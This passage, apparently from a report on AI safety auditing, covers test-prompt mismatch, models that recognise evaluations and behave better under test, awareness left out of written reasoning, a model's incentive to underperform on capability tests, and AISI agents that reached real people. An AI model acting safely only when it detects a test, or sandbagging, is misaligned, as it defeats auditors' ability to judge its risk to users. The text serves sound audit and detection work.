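harm rate in use ≤ c × (harm rate on test prompts) + u.

If a model's failure rate could be five times higher in use than on test prompts, an auditor has to show that the rate on test prompts is below 0.2% to certify a rate below 1% in use. That takes 1,497 harmless replies instead of 299, even if the test leaves out none of the prompts that occur in use. If it leaves out 2% of them, no sample size is enough, because the model could fail on all of that 2%.

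A mismatch between benchmark prompts and real prompts can also produce false positives. Suppose 1 real prompt in 500 resembles those in a benchmark of harmful requests, and the model fails on 5% of these prompts and on no others. Its harm rate in use is 1 in 10,000, but an audit that used only benchmark prompts would report a breach of a 1-in-1,000 limit.

Kaur measured how much two benchmarks, AdvBench and HarmBench, differ from ordinary use by comparing their prompts with 9,089 real queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of chatbot conversations. The study used two measures of similarity, one based on shared words and the other on numerical representations of meaning. Benchmark prompts had an average similarity of 0.18 to 0.19 with each other, but only 0.055 to 0.057 with the user queries.

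That gap is a weak measure of the mismatch, because people ask chatbots about all kinds of things and two random user queries may also have little in common. Queries with similar wording can also differ in their risk of harm. Kaur adds that the user queries represent ordinary use, not deliberate attacks. The benchmarks could be close to what attackers write, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks to compare them with, and thinks building one should come before enlarging the benchmarks.

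The best fix is to draw prompts from real traffic, with users' private details removed. If that isn't possible, the auditor can divide the prompts into groups and weight each group by its share of real use. This only works if every important group has enough prompts. Suppose questions about drug doses make up 20% of real use but only 10 of the 1,000 test prompts. If all ten replies are harmless, the upper bound on that group's harm rate is still 26%, so these questions alone could add 5 percentage points to the overall harm rate in real use.

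### Models that recognise a test

A model may also behave differently because it has recognised the audit. Researchers call the ability to recognise tests "evaluation awareness". *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) cites evidence that leading models can tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use much better than chance. The paper distinguishes between recognising a test, saying so in the written reasoning, and acting on it, because a model can do the first without the others.

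Suppose an unacceptable chatbot would give a harmful reply once in 100 real conversations, but recognises nine in ten test prompts as tests and gives no harmful replies to those. Its harm rate in the audit is 1 in 1,000, exactly the acceptable limit. An auditor who presumes non-compliance will pass it 99.6% of the time after 1,000 replies, and more replies will make the wrong verdict more certain.

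Clean results can prove only a limited amount if the model might recognise that it is being audited, just as they can if the trials might not be independent. If there is a 10% chance that an unsafe model recognises every test in the audit and behaves well throughout, no number of clean replies can lower the odds that the model is unsafe by more than a factor of ten. Running several different tests doesn't raise this limit if the model recognises all of them.

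Recognizing a test could also cause false positives, because a model that takes a scenario for a game may do things that it wouldn't do to real people. AISI says that its analysis so far has given mixed results, and that it can't yet be certain whether the agents in its incident understood that they were acting in the real world.

The evidence is mixed on how much a model's behaviour changes when it recognises a test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reviews several experiments. In one, by Schoen and colleagues (2025), reasoning about being tested made models take covert actions less often, so part of the apparent benefit of training against scheming may come from recognising the test. Aranguri and Bloom (2026) found that such reasoning raised Kimi K2.5's refusal rate on a safety benchmark. But Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff (2026) inserted similar remarks into the reasoning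 of open models and found little effect on their answers. An auditor therefore has to measure the effect in the model under test rather than apply a standard correction.

Developers usually measure evaluation awareness by having a second model search the written reasoning for remarks such as "this appears to be a test". *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reports that system cards, the documents developers publish about a new model's tests, typically get their rates this way, including 2026 cards from Anthropic and OpenAI. These rates count only what the model writes down. In a study reviewed in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, models trained on documents about how evaluations work scored as safer without mentioning that they were being tested. A rate of zero therefore doesn't show that awareness had no effect.

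An auditor can test for the effect directly by preparing two versions of each prompt, one with obvious signs of a test and one without. In the example above, if the model recognised nine in ten of the obvious versions and none of the realistic ones, the auditor would need about 830 prompts per version to detect the difference with 80% power. But if the model recognises both versions equally often, the harm rates will be equal even though both are too low. Researchers can also alter a model's internal activations to weaken its awareness of being tested and see whether it becomes less safe. This requires access to the model's internals, and the change may affect more than awareness.

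Auditors can use positive controls to check methods for detecting test awareness. They can train a model to recognise tests without saying that it does, then see whether the method detects this. If the method misses it, a negative result on the real model shouldn't reassure anyone. Even a method that passes may still miss awareness that a model acquired in some other way.

The most direct remedy is to make the test more realistic, but this carries risks. AISI gave its agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters to measure the models' maximum capabilities. This setup let the agents reach real people, and the 8% rate doesn't apply to the public versions, which have filters. AISI now plans finer controls on internet access that preserve as much realism as possible, and monitoring that can block dangerous actions during a test.

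### Tests that don't bring out what a model can do

Tests of dangerous capabilities can fail even if the model isn't hiding anything. If the evaluators' tools are poor or their tasks are too easy, repeating the test a thousand times gives a precise measurement of a weak attempt. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, describe this with a theoretical model. They place capabilities on a scale of danger from 0 to 10 and give the tests a sensitivity r at each level. The evaluators report the highest level that any test detects, which is a lower bound on the true level. If the danger threshold is at y* and the AI system has reached level y, the chance that the tests miss the crossing is

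exp(−the total sensitivity between y* and y).

Suppose the threshold is level 5, the system has reached level 10, and the sensitivity is 0.5 at every level. The sensitivity between levels 5 and 10 adds up to 2.5, so the chance of missing the crossing is e^(−2.5), or 8%. If the sensitivity falls to 0.1 above level 6 because nobody has built harder tests, the total is 0.9 and the chance of a miss rises to 41%. If the threshold is also moved to level 8, where only the weak tests apply, the chance is 82%. Better tests below the threshold would not change these figures.

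The numbers are illustrative, and the model puts all dangers on a single scale. It also assumes that tests never report a danger that isn't there, so it can't be used to study how harder tests might affect false positives. Bova and colleagues list a system's incentive to underperform as one reason why sensitivity may fall at the most dangerous levels. They recommend dividing effort between tests near the current estimate and tests of more severe dangers, since concentrating on either can leave a gap.

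Evaluators can look for such a gap by changing the set-up and seeing whether the results improve. For example, they could give the model better tools, more time or worked examples, and keep the set-up in which it performs best. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES, 2026) includes these elicitation experiments in its best-practice guidance on automated evaluations. If success rises from 0 in 20 attempts to 8 in 20, the earlier clean result reflected the set-up more than the model. If nothing changes, the negative result is more credible, but only for the kinds of help the evaluators tried.
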